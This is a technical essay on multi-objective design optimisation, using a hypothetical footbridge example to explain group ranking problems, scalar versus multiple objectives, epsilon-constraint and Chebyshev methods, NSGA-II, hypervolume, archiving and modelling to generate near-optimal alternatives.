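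| Criterion | Marks out of 5 (X, Y, Z) | Ranks, 3 = best (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Safety | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Controllability | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Revenue | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total | 14, 13, 11 | 8, 9, 7 |

X wins on marks and Y wins on ranks. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the change to Arrow's condition that other designs should not affect a comparison between two. A simpler explanation is that ranks discard the size of each difference. Converting marks to ranks shrinks X's lead over Y on safety from four points to two, but leaves Y's leads on the other criteria at one point each. This supports Scott and Antonsson's view that the size of differences matters. But even the marks are meaningful only if a point of safety is worth a point of yield, which nobody had established.

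Hazelrigg's central claim, that no general method turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, holds because it is the theorem itself. His claim that circles are normal is much weaker. Three people can rank three designs in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a circle. If rankings are random, the proportion approaches 100% as the numbers of people and designs grow, but real rankings are seldom random. In Broniatowski's simulations, a modest amount of shared structure in how people saw the alternatives kept the probability of a circle below about 5%. That result is more reassuring for a team of engineers than for a council and its residents, who may share much less. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, accept that one common method breaks an Arrow condition, but doubt that the practical consequences are as serious as the theoretical ones.

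Scott and Antonsson are right where someone with authority can say how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, and Franssen is right where nobody can. Jacobs and colleagues expect the second situation to be much more common, partly because people refuse to trade some values, such as safety, for any gain elsewhere. McComb and colleagues think the theorem stops applying once a team has agreed on its criteria. But the three councillors use the same three criteria and their collective preference still cycles, because they disagree about how to trade one criterion against another. A team therefore has to agree on those trade-offs as well.

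### The same argument in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single numerical reward is sufficient to explain intelligence, and that this number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that weighted combinations miss some solutions and that no single number can represent strict priorities.

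The first objection applies to weighted sums, not to every possible score, and strict priorities cause trouble only when there are infinitely many options. More usefully for designers, a program that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change. Similarly, a team that stored cost and carbon for every bridge can rank the bridges again in seconds, without the re-evaluation it would need if it had stored only the total.

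Later papers have mostly looked for the conditions under which one score is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the related claim that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward, and specifies what must be true of goals for the claim to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode a goal only if the goal meets the completeness condition, meaning that any two options can be compared.

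*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that maximising a single reward can fail when there is a limit to respect. An animal with a budget for risk may do best by foraging at random half the time, but maximising one reward never requires randomness. This matters little for a bridge, because a town builds it once and engineers can impose the limit separately. *LEMUR* (2026) raises the more practical concern that the standard way of training models on human comparisons reduces those comparisons to one reward and can mix up distinct criteria.

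### Whether one score will do

A team can usually settle the question for its own project before the search starts, by asking:

- Who has the authority to set the prices, and will they state them in ordinary units? "Equal weights" is not an answer, but "3,000 euros per tonne" is.
- Will they accept what those prices imply? Someone who names 3,000 euros per tonne should turn down a bridge that costs 700,000 euros more and saves 60 tonnes. If they would want that bridge, their price is wrong or it isn't constant.
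- Does the same design win at every price that anyone defends? On cost and carbon, B is the best of the five bridges at any price between about 1,700 and 4,000 euros per tonne. If all the proposed prices lie in that range, the disagreement doesn't affect the result.
- Could an omitted quality change the winner? At 3,000 euros per tonne, D beats B if a day of river closure costs more than 16,250 euros. A harbour master can probably say whether that is plausible.
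- How much would a mistake cost? A score is fine for spacing bolts, where there are thousands of small choices and an engineer can easily change any of them. A bridge may stand for a century.

If the answers are reassuring, one score is enough, and the team should report its weights next to the winning design. If the answers are mixed, the team can still use a score to settle details within each kind of bridge, but should keep the objectives separate when choosing between kinds. If nobody can give weights, or several people give weights that lead to different bridges, the team should keep the objectives separate throughout.

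### Drawing out the objectives

Keeping objectives separate only helps if the list of objectives is reasonably complete, and people are bad at listing what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective relevant to an important personal decision. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 and marked which ones they had already written down.

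| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, with importance ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, with a week to think | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including many important ones. In the second study, 35% did not list the objective they ranked first, and 79% missed at least one of their top five. The internship group did no better, even though they were making a real decision at the time and had a reminder to keep thinking about it.

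The ratings suggest that students mostly cared about the objectives they had missed and later ticked on the master list. Some may have ticked things they hardly cared about, since ticking a box is easier than recalling an objective. On a nine-point scale, the internship group gave the missed objectives an average of 6.8 and the listed ones 7.4. A decoy objective that the researchers had added, about mentoring other employees, averaged only 2.9. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions, and results about choosing a school may not apply to designing a bridge.

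Their case study is closer to a design project. Keeney interviewed twelve executives of Seagate's new software business for about an hour each, then sent each executive their own list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half.

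Seeing other people's lists of objectives helped in these studies, but more thinking time didn't. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) also tested prompts for people working alone. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better.

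For the footbridge, the town could ask an engineer, the harbour master, a maintenance crew, a contractor and some residents to each list their objectives under headings such as construction, daily use, upkeep and removal. The harbour master would almost certainly list river closure. The town could then tell everyone that their lists are probably missing something important and ask for more. Finally, it would combine the lists and ask everyone to tick the items that matter to them.

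The combined list will be too long for an optimiser, and it will mix ends with means. "Use timber" is usually a means to low carbon. If it were treated as an objective, E, the reclaimed steel bridge, would score worse despite having the lowest carbon. Asking why each item matters usually shows which are means, and these can still suggest kinds of design to try. Costs from different sources can go into one total, since *On the use of utility theory in engineering design* lists treating them differently as a common misuse of the theory. Anything important that nobody can calculate, such as the look of the bridge, should stay on a written list for people to judge later.

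### Separating limits from preferences

Many preferences reach the engineer as limits, because "no more than 600 tonnes" is easier to write in a brief than how much each extra tonne matters. For each limit, the team can ask the person responsible for it what would happen if a design missed it by 1%. If the deck would be unsafe or the bridge would be illegal, the limit is a true constraint. If someone would only be disappointed, the quality belongs among the objectives, perhaps with a much looser limit to keep the search away from absurd designs.

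Some qualities need both a constraint and an objective. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a product's strength. If strength falls below a certain level, no saving in cost or time can compensate. Above that level, designers may trade extra strength against other things. A constraint can set the true minimum, and an objective can then measure the strength beyond it. Tres Junior and colleagues treated the acceleration of their deck in the same way.

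Values that people refuse to trade are harder to handle. Every bridge carries some risk to pedestrians, so the optimiser needs a numerical limit even if a resident says that no saving justifies any risk. If people call safety "non-negotiable" without setting that limit, the programmer has to choose it. The team should ask what level of risk is acceptable, record who set it, and find out who may change it.

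### Checking which kinds of design are possible

The choice of design variables can exclude more designs than any limit, and the excluded designs never appear among the rejected ones. Every footbridge in Tres Junior and colleagues' search had two steel beams and a concrete slab. That was reasonable for a study of that type of bridge, but a town that ran the same search to decide what to build would never see a timber arch, however many objectives it listed.

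Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, argue that analysts often narrow the decision like this before they begin, and then study a few options in great detail. They recommend starting with a strategy table, which lists each choice, its alternatives and the ways in which choices depend on each other. A simple one for the footbridge might be:

| Choice | Alternatives | Dependencies |
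|---|---|---|
| Main material | New steel, reclaimed steel, timber, concrete | Reclaimed steel depends on local supply |
| Form | Beam, truss, arch | No concrete truss |
| Construction | On site, prefabricated | Prefabrication needs access for a crane |

These choices give 24 combinations, or 22 without the concrete trusses, and the five bridges in the example cover only a few of them. The table also shows that prefabrication and timber are separate choices. A prefabricated steel beam might close the river for only a few days and cost much less than D, but nobody has evaluated one.

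Exploring every combination takes computing time. As a rule of thumb for comparing combinations under uncertainty, Kozlova and colleagues suggest 100 simulation runs per combination for each uncertain input, plus another 100 per combination. With 22 combinations and two uncertain inputs, such as the prices of steel and timber, that is 6,600 runs. At ten minutes each, they would take about 46 days on one machine, so a team would normally use rough formulas at this stage and save detailed simulation for later.

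To test a set of variables quickly, the team can collect about ten real bridges from similar sites, along with any proposals the town has already received, and try to describe each one using the variables. If no combination of settings produces one of these bridges, the search cannot find it or anything like it. The team should then add the missing choice or write down why it is leaving out that kind of bridge.

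Different kinds of bridge often need different variables. An arch, for example, has a rise, which a beam lacks. Fitting them all into one model can be awkward, and engineers may leave out the unusual kinds to simplify it. It is often easier to search each kind separately, as De Weer and colleagues did with their three truss layouts, and compare the results afterwards. This also gives engineers the best designs of each kind, including kinds that a combined search would have dropped early.

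## Computing the trade-offs among stated objectives

Once a team has settled its objectives, limits and design variables, a program can compute the trade-off front. Weighted sums would still miss C because it lies behind the straight line between B and E. Other methods can find C, and the choice among them depends mainly on how long a design takes to evaluate and whether a solver can prove that a result is the best possible.

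### Capping all the objectives but one

The epsilon-constraint method minimises one objective while capping each of the others, as with the 600-tonne carbon limit under which the optimiser returned C earlier. It then solves the problem again with different caps to show how loosening or tightening a limit changes the lowest achievable value of the minimised objective.

Mavrotas and Florios (2013) set out the steps in *An improved version of the augmented epsilon-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*. The program first optimises each objective alone and records the results in a payoff table. For the footbridge, minimising cost gives A, with 800 tonnes of carbon, and minimising carbon gives E, with 200. The program then divides the range from 800 to 200 tonnes into equal intervals and finds the cheapest bridge under each carbon cap.

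| Carbon cap (tonnes) | Cheapest bridge | Unused carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | A | 0 |
| 700 | B | 80 |
| 600 | C | 40 |
| 500 | E | 300 |
| 400 | E | 200 |
| 300 | E | 100 |
| 200 | E | 0 |

Under the 500-tonne cap, E leaves 300 tonnes unused. The cap falls by 100 tonnes per run, so the last three runs would only find E again, and AUGMECON2 skips them.

If the caps are too far apart, the runs miss some designs. With caps 200 tonnes apart, they return A, C and E but never B. If carbon can only take certain values, such as multiples of 10 tonnes, the program can instead set each new cap at the next value below the last result. After finding B, at 620 tonnes, it would set the cap at 610 and find C. With two objectives, this method finds every point on the front.

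Ties need care as well. Suppose another bridge costs 2.3 million euros, like B, but emits 650 tonnes. Under the 700-tonne cap both are cheapest, and a solver might return the worse one. Mavrotas and Florios prevent this with a small reward for unused allowance. For the footbridge, their formula becomes:

quantity to minimise = cost − δ × (unused carbon ÷ carbon range)

The factor δ is between 0.000001 and 0.001, too small to outweigh a real difference in cost. Bridge B leaves 80 tonnes unused and the other leaves 50, so B ranks higher.

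The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Ten steps give 11 caps for each objective except the one being optimised, so two objectives need 11 runs, three need 121 and five need 14,641 if no runs are skipped. With three or more objectives, the payoff table can also understate how bad an objective gets along the front, so it is safer to start with looser caps than those taken from the table.

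The method works best when a solver can find exact answers, as it can for many models with linear formulas and whole-number choices. *eps-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, an example supplied with the GAMS modelling software, applies it to electricity generation, where the objectives are production cost, carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on external oil and gas. For each answer, an exact solver also proves that no cheaper plan meets the caps. If every evaluation needs a slow simulation, there is no such proof, and 121 separate searches would probably take too long.

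### Minimising the worst shortfall

The Chebyshev score uses weights, like a weighted sum, but it can find C. A design's shortfall on an objective is its distance from the best value, after rescaling. The score is the largest weighted shortfall, and the lowest score wins:

score = the larger of w × rescaled cost and (1 − w) × rescaled carbon

| Bridge | Weighted cost shortfall | Weighted carbon shortfall | Score at equal weights |
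|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.275 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

C wins because neither of its shortfalls is large. As the weight on cost rises from 0 to 1, the winner changes from E to C at about 0.38, to B at about 0.58 and to A at about 0.87. Every bridge on the front therefore wins for some weights. D comes close at equal weights but can never beat C, because C is better on both objectives.

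The score still depends on how the program rescales the objectives. Adding the useless 2,000-tonne bridge back to the table changes the winner at equal weights from C to B. The score also reflects only the largest shortfall, so at equal weights, a bridge with C's carbon could cost 200,000 euros more than C and still tie with it. Programs usually break such ties by adding a very small weighted sum to the score.

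Chebyshev scoring suits a team that wants one balanced design, or a few designs from different weights. MOEA/D, a common algorithm, also uses it, splitting a problem into many Chebyshev scores with different weights and optimising them together. RBFMOpt, which is meant for slow simulations, combines Chebyshev scores with a surrogate that it updates after each simulation, much as Røstum and colleagues updated theirs for the bridge girder.

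### Evolving a population

NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced, improves a whole population of designs and needs neither weights nor caps. Each generation has four steps:

1. The program mixes and varies existing designs to make an equal number of new ones.
2. It pools old and new designs and sorts them into layers. The first layer contains the designs that nothing in the pool dominates. The program sets these aside, and the designs that nothing left dominates form the next layer, and so on.
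3. It fills the next population layer by layer until a layer doesn't fit.
4. From that layer, it keeps the designs with the most space around them.

Crowding distance measures the space around a design. For each objective, the program sorts the designs in the layer by their values and divides the gap between a design's two neighbours by the objective's range. It then adds the results across objectives. Designs at either end have only one neighbour, so the program gives them an infinite distance, which protects them from being discarded.

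Among the five footbridges, A, B, C and E form the first layer and D forms the second. Suppose the next population has room for three. A and E stay because they are at the ends. The other two distances are:

B: (3.0 − 2.0) ÷ 2.0 + (800 − 560) ÷ 600 = 0.90

C: (4.0 − 2.3) ÷ 2.0 + (620 − 200) ÷ 600 = 1.55

The program therefore deletes B, even though B is the best bridge at any carbon price between about 1,700 and 4,000 euros per tonne. Crowding distance measures how evenly the designs are spaced, which is a poor guide to the design people would choose.

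The original NSGA-II can also delete both of two similar designs, because each makes the other look crowded and the algorithm removes all surplus designs at once. A variant described in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) recalculates the distances after each deletion, so it is more likely to keep one of the pair.

NSGA-II suits problems where a team can run thousands of evaluations and has no formula that an exact solver could use. It cannot prove that any design it returns is Pareto-optimal.

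### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare sets of designs by their hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives and a volume when there are three. The user picks a reference point that is worse than the designs of interest, such as 5 million euros and 1,000 tonnes. On a chart of cost against carbon, each bridge covers the rectangle between itself and that point. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

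*Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) defines a design's contribution as the amount by which the total would fall without it. For the four bridges on the front, the contributions, in million euros times tonnes, are:

| Bridge | Reference point at 5 million euros, 1,000 tonnes | Reference point at 4.2 million euros, 850 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
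| A | 60 | 15 |
| B | 126 | 126 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| E | 360 | 72 |

According to *Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023), if one set matches or beats every design in another set, and the reverse is not true, the first set always has the higher hypervolume. Few other measures share this property. Hypervolume is therefore a sound way to check whether a longer run has made progress.

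Hypervolume is a weaker guide to whether people have enough to choose from. Moving the reference point changes the contributions of the designs at the ends, and in this example it cuts E's contribution by four-fifths. Adding D to these four would not increase the hypervolume, wherever the reference point is. Hypervolume measures how far the designs push the front outwards on the stated objectives, and does not count an unusual material or a shorter river closure.

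Some algorithms, such as SMS-EMOA, use hypervolume contributions instead of crowding distance to decide which designs to delete. If the algorithm could keep only three bridges, this rule would delete A or C with the more distant reference point, and A with the nearer one. NSGA-II would delete B. All of these bridges are Pareto-optimal, so the option people lose depends on a deletion rule that most of them have never seen.

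### More than three or four objectives

Each added objective makes it less likely that one design dominates another. If the objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two random designs dominates the other is one half with two objectives, and it halves with each further objective.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two random designs dominates the other | Pareto-optimal designs expected among 1,000 |
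|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 3 | 25% | 29 |
| 5 | 6% | 157 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765 |

With ten objectives, sorting by dominance removes fewer than a quarter of the designs, so the result depends mostly on how the program thins out the first layer. Crowding distance does this badly. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) gives an example with four objectives and five designs. Four of the designs form two pairs of near-duplicates. The fifth has a value of 100 on every objective and is far from both pairs. But on each objective, one of the pairs has values of 99 and 101, on either side of the fifth design's. Crowding distance treats the objectives separately, so the isolated design looks the most crowded and NSGA-II would delete it first.

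This cannot happen with two objectives, because sorting a front by cost also sorts it by carbon in reverse, so each design has the same neighbours in both orders. Zheng and Doerr proved that on a very simple test problem with three or more objectives, NSGA-II keeps missing a fixed share of the front for an exponentially long time, even with a population several times larger than the front. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the result to another test problem, with four or more objectives. The proofs rely on many designs having exactly the same value on an objective. This is less common with continuous variables, but Zheng and Doerr expect similar trouble there.

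Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, replace crowding distance with a measure that uses all the objectives together, and prove that it solves the problem on standard tests. NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, keeps the designs spread out by using reference points placed evenly across the range of objective values. SMS-EMOA also performs well on these tests, but its hypervolume contributions take much longer to calculate with four or more objectives. However, *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025), on making silicon crystals, cites evidence that NSGA-II can beat NSGA-III when the objectives are correlated.

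A large Pareto front is hard to read, whichever algorithm computes it. Mavrotas and Florios mention a problem with only three objectives and 200 items to include or leave out. Its complete front had 27,260 solutions and took about 51 hours to compute.

A team can often reduce the number of objectives before the search. If two objectives rise and fall together across a few hundred sample designs, one of them may be enough. Before dropping an objective, the team should check which designs would no longer be on the front. Dropping river closure would remove only D, but D is the one bridge with a short closure.

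Another option is to search one region of the front more closely. Tanabe (2023), in *On the Unbounded External Archive and Population Size*, tested methods that aim at a point chosen by the decision-maker. When few evaluations were available, most of these methods worked well with smaller populations than usual, even with many objectives. A focused search reveals little about the rest of the front, so a rough search of the whole front should come first.

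### The archive and the final population

An algorithm with a fixed population size has to delete good designs during the run to make room for others. Li and colleagues show how these deletions can make a population worse over time. For example, suppose there is room for three bridges, the population is A, B and E, and the search finds F and then G.

| Bridge | Cost (million euros) | Carbon (tonnes) |
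|---|---|---|
| B | 2.3 | 620 |
| F | 3.4 | 350 |
| G | 2.6 | 630 |

When F arrives, B has a crowding distance of 1.45 and F has 1.55, so the program deletes B. When G arrives, G has a crowding distance of 1.45 and F has 1.42, so the program deletes F. The final population is A, G and E. B is cheaper and cleaner than G, but the program had already deleted B and could not compare the two. The program also deleted F, even though no other design dominates it.

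*Effects of Archive Size on Computation Time and Solution Quality* (2022) reports that final populations often include designs that are worse than ones the program discarded earlier, and that a selection from an archive is better. *Algorithm Configurations of MOEA/D with an Unbounded External Archive* (2020) notes that if the designs shown to decision-makers come from an archive with no size limit, the final population does not have to be good, so the algorithm can use its population purely for exploring.

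Li and colleagues warn that an archive without a size limit often takes too many computing resources to maintain. This is a problem when the program compares each new design with the whole archive during the search. Writing every design to a file and filtering it afterwards takes far fewer resources, since 5,000 designs with 22 variables and three objectives take up about one megabyte. The file should include dominated designs, because archives in this research usually keep only non-dominated ones and would have deleted D.

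### Eighteen optimisers and one office

*When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (Ambrosini, 2026) measured how much the choice of optimiser affects what a designer gets. The test problem was a 27-square-metre office in Stuttgart with 22 design variables, including insulation thickness, window sill height and shading position. The three objectives were energy demand, overheating and daylight. A surrogate model calculated them, so every optimiser was tested on the same problem.

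Ambrosini compared 18 configurations from three Grasshopper plug-ins and several Python libraries. Seventeen had 5,000 evaluations per run, split in three ways, from about 20 designs over 250 generations to about 100 designs over 50 generations. The other, RBFMOpt, had 500 evaluations.

Four versions of NSGA-II differed by up to 5% in hypervolume and two versions of MOEA/D by up to 24%, whereas standard library versions of three different algorithms were within 3% of each other. Advice about settings didn't transfer between versions. When the population increased from 20 designs to 100, hypervolume rose by 7.2% for one plug-in's NSGA-II and fell by 3.3% for another's, although the fall could be due to chance. Ambrosini then copied the plug-ins' documented settings into an open-source NSGA-II. This reproduced most of one plug-in's response to population size but didn't explain why the other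 two did worse than the library version.

The choice of which designs to report could matter more. Some configurations lost up to a third of their hypervolume when Ambrosini counted only the final population instead of the archive, but configurations that selected designs by hypervolume lost at most 3.5%.

The differences look smaller in the units a designer would use. Ambrosini set nine combinations of overheating and daylight targets and, for each one, compared the lowest energy demand that each configuration found. In the median case, 14 of the 18 configurations came within 2 kWh per square metre per year of the best result from any configuration. The surrogate's typical error in energy demand was 2.84 kWh, so its predictions could not reliably distinguish these 14.

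The other four optimisers were 2.6 to 3.3 kWh behind. In a typical run, six optimisers, including those four, found no design that met the strictest targets. A designer using one of the six might have concluded that the targets were impossible, even though other optimisers had met them.

The algorithms also found designs in different parts of the front. Ambrosini combined the best designs from all the configurations and divided them into quarters by overheating. Of the designs from the NSGA family, 90% were in the quarter with the most overheating. All the designs from methods that split the problem up, such as MOEA/D, were in the quarter with the least. SMS-EMOA found designs in all four quarters. It ranked eighth by hypervolume but third on the design targets.

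These results come from one emulated problem. The surrogate approximates an earlier surrogate, and its predictions of overheating and daylight match the full building simulation poorly. Its typical overheating error is 851 degree-hours, larger than any of the targets (100, 250 and 500), so a design that met a target in the surrogate could easily miss it in the simulation. The plug-ins also had only five runs per setting, too few to detect moderate differences.

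Ambrosini develops SilverHawk, one of the plug-ins, which supplied nine of the 18 configurations, including the two with the highest hypervolume. Nobody else can rerun those nine until SilverHawk is public. In the comparison of NSGA-II versions, though, SilverHawk's came last on average. The archive result is the easiest to trust because it compares two sets of designs from the same run, so it depends less on the surrogate's accuracy or on who wrote the optimiser. The size of the loss would probably differ on another problem.

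### Budget, repeated runs and records

The first thing to measure is how long one evaluation takes. The full simulation of the Stuttgart office takes about seven minutes, so 500 evaluations would take two and a half days on one machine and 5,000 would take 24 days. For a few hundred simulations, model-based search is the better choice, since RBFMOpt was ahead of every population-based method after 500 evaluations. With the surrogate, a population-based method needed about 50 milliseconds per evaluation. The best of these methods beat RBFMOpt's 500-evaluation result in under a minute, while RBFMOpt took 2.7 minutes to reach it.

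A team should keep some of its simulation budget for use after the first search. In a week, one machine can run 1,440 seven-minute simulations. That allows two model-based searches of 500 simulations each, with 440 left to fill gaps in the Pareto front and recheck the best designs.

Most of these searches start from random designs, so it helps to run them several times. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a particular kind of design, five independent runs will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten will all miss it 3% of the time. Using at least two different algorithms is better still, because NSGA-II and MOEA/D strongly favoured opposite ends of the office's front. The team can then pool the designs from every run and filter them together. When a new run no longer improves the pooled front by more than the model's error, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

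Repeated runs can also show that very different designs perform equally well. In *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws*, Fu, Kashala and colleagues (2026) searched for patterns of tiny bumps that would give a surface a chosen relationship between load and friction. They ran 400 independent searches for one target and found many different surfaces that met it. They then compared these surfaces to find what they had in common, which let them describe the pattern with three numbers instead of a separate height for every bump.

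If the pooled front has a wide gap, the team can check whether the search missed designs there by capping one objective and searching again. For example, design C has 560 tonnes of carbon and design E has 200, so the team could cap carbon at 400 tonnes and search for the cheapest bridge. If several runs return only E, the gap is probably real.

For every design it evaluates, the program should save:

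- the design variables
- each objective in its original units, before any weights, rescaling or penalties
- the result of each constraint check, including the amount by which a design failed
- the run it came from and when the program evaluated it.

For every run, the team should also record the optimiser's version, settings, population size and random seed, since Ambrosini's results show that the name "NSGA-II" alone does not identify what ran. With these records, the team can still add an objective such as river closure after the search, as long as the variables include each bridge's construction method.

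## Finding alternatives that score slightly worse

Good records let a team recover bridge D only if the program evaluated it. A search that minimises cost and carbon may stop exploring prefabricated timber once it finds something cheaper and lower in carbon, and so never reach D. To find such designs reliably, a team has to look for them deliberately. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) is a family of methods for finding valid designs that score almost as well as the best one but differ from it as much as possible.

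### Why look behind the front

MGA grew out of public planning. E. Downey Brill's 1979 paper, *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, criticised the habit of building models to obtain "the answer". It argued that models leave out important parts of a planning problem, so the best plan may lie behind the trade-off front. Brill called this area, where Bridge D lies, the "inferior region".

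Adding the missing aims as objectives is not always possible. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Chang and Hopkins observed that a planning problem often has many solutions that score nearly the same on the modelled issues but are drastically different designs. Some of these may be much better on issues the model leaves out.

This is why MGA looks for designs that differ. A timber arch 10 centimetres wider than C would close the river for about as long as C does. A bridge with another material, form and construction method is much more likely to differ in closure time, upkeep and appearance. It may be worse on all three, and people have to look at it to find out. Chang, Brill and Hopkins tried several search methods on a wastewater treatment plan, and wanted alternatives that were "good and different".

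### Setting a budget for difference

The basic method has four steps:

1. Minimise cost in the usual way.
2. Choose a slack, such as 5%, and require every further design to cost no more than (1 + slack) × the least cost.
3. Replace the cost objective with one that favours designs unlike those already found, and solve again.
4. Repeat the third step until no new designs appear or there are enough to consider.

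Suppose an energy planner needs exactly 100 units of supply. Wind costs 50 per unit and solar costs 51. The cheapest plan is all wind, at 5,000. Each unit of solar that replaces a unit of wind adds 1 to the cost, so the slack limits how much solar the plan can include.

| Slack | Budget | Most solar possible (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5,025 | 25 |
| 1% | 5,050 | 50 |
| 2% | 5,100 | 100 |

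The cheapest plan here is to build only wind. If the plan is allowed to cost 1% more, half the supply can be solar, and at 2% more all of it can. Modellers call this a flat optimum, because a large change in the design hardly changes the cost. Building only wind is the right answer to the calculation but weak advice, because all solar would be the cheapest plan if the price of solar turned out 3% lower than estimated.

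MGA can also show that no substantially different design scores nearly as well as the best one. If solar cost 75 per unit, 2% slack would allow only four units of it, and the case for wind would be strong.

There may be a choice of designs even when no loss in score is allowed. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* that optimisation researchers have known since the 1970s that a problem can have several exactly optimal solutions. For example, if wind and solar both cost 50, every mixture of them is optimal, and the one a planner sees depends on how the solver works.

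### Slack around a trade-off front

Allowing slack on cost alone is a poor way to find bridge D. D costs 3.1 million euros, 55% more than the cheapest bridge, A, which costs 2.0 million. Enough slack to include D would also admit every other bridge up to that price, however much carbon it emitted. The team needs to measure slack from the Pareto front instead.

With 5% slack, a valid design is near-Pareto-optimal if there is a design on the front for which both of these hold:

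cost ≤ 1.05 × cost of the front design

carbon ≤ 1.05 × carbon of the same front design

Measured from C, the limits are 3.15 million euros and 588 tonnes. D costs 3.1 million and emits 570 tonnes, so it is back among the options. Bridge G, which appeared in the last section at 2.6 million euros and 630 tonnes, stays out because it costs 13% more than B and emits 12.5% more than C. Cost and carbon must both be compared with the same design, because otherwise a design could pass if its cost were compared with E's and its carbon with A's.

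The earlier check on the Pareto filter used a similar rule, but it could only recover designs that the program had stored. Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, search the region near the front for new designs. They choose the objectives and the variables to diversify, compute the front, decide how far behind it to look, and generate alternatives there. They tested the method on the supply of power and heat to homes in a municipality, with cost and emissions as the objectives.

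Finke and colleagues see the two methods as complementary. A multi-objective search handles aims a team can state and calculate beforehand, while MGA covers other aims indirectly, through the variety of its designs. They warn that combining the methods adds complexity that not every study needs.

A version that needs less computation would be enough for the footbridge. The team caps carbon at 600 tonnes and finds that C is the cheapest bridge. It then allows costs up to 5% above C's and searches within both limits for the bridge least like C. D meets both limits. Repeating this at a few other carbon caps would roughly cover the front.

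Both versions can only diversify the design variables, so they will find D only if construction method is one of them.

### Ways of searching

Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) explain in *ORACLE* that most MGA methods in energy planning minimise a weighted sum of quantities that planners care about, such as the capacity of each technology, while keeping to the budget. A positive weight pushes a quantity down and a negative weight pushes it up. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

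**Hop-skip-jump**, the original method of Brill, Chang and Hopkins, adds 1 to a quantity's weight each time a design uses it. In the example with 1% slack, the first design is all wind, so wind gets a weight of 1 and solar gets 0. Minimising the weighted total gives 50 units of each. Wind's weight then rises to 2 and solar's to 1, the next run returns the same half-and-half design, and the search stops. Each run depends on the one before, so a team can't run them in parallel. The method also adds the same weight whether a design uses a little solar or a lot, although a later variant weights each quantity by how much of it a design used.

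**Random directions** draws each weight at random between −1 and 1. In the example, about half the runs return all wind and the rest return the half-and-half design. The runs are independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers. With unlimited runs the method would find every corner of the near-optimal region, but the user has no way to know how many runs are enough.

**Minimum-maximum search** takes one quantity at a time and finds the least and the most of it that the budget allows. Searching six technologies takes at most twelve runs, two for each. The results are easy to explain, for example "between 0 and 50 units of solar", but they show only the extremes.

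**SPORES**, short for spatially explicit practically optimal results, gives a separate penalty to each technology in each place, so moving wind farms from north to south counts as a different plan even if total capacity stays the same. Many of its runs also push one technology towards its minimum or maximum, which helps find designs that penalties alone would miss.

**Modelling all alternatives** tries to map the whole region. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) describes two phases, finding the boundary and then sampling inside it. In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters, 2025), the program runs a minimum-maximum search and finds the smallest convex shape that contains the results. It then searches outwards from each face of the shape, adds what it finds, and repeats until the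 volume stops growing. Every point inside the shape is a blend of designs that meet the budget, so the program can generate about a million alternatives within seconds.

| Method | Parallel runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hop-skip-jump | No | Tends to explore the region poorly |
| Random directions | Yes | Gives no sign of when to stop |
| Minimum-maximum | Yes | Finds extremes and few mixtures |
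| SPORES | Partly | No guarantee of full coverage |
| Modelling all alternatives | No | Practical for only about eight quantities |

Blending works when the model is convex, meaning that a mixture of two valid designs is also valid. For example, averaging a plan with 100 units of wind and one with 50 gives a sensible plan with 75. Blending a truss bridge with an arch bridge, however, may not produce a valid bridge.

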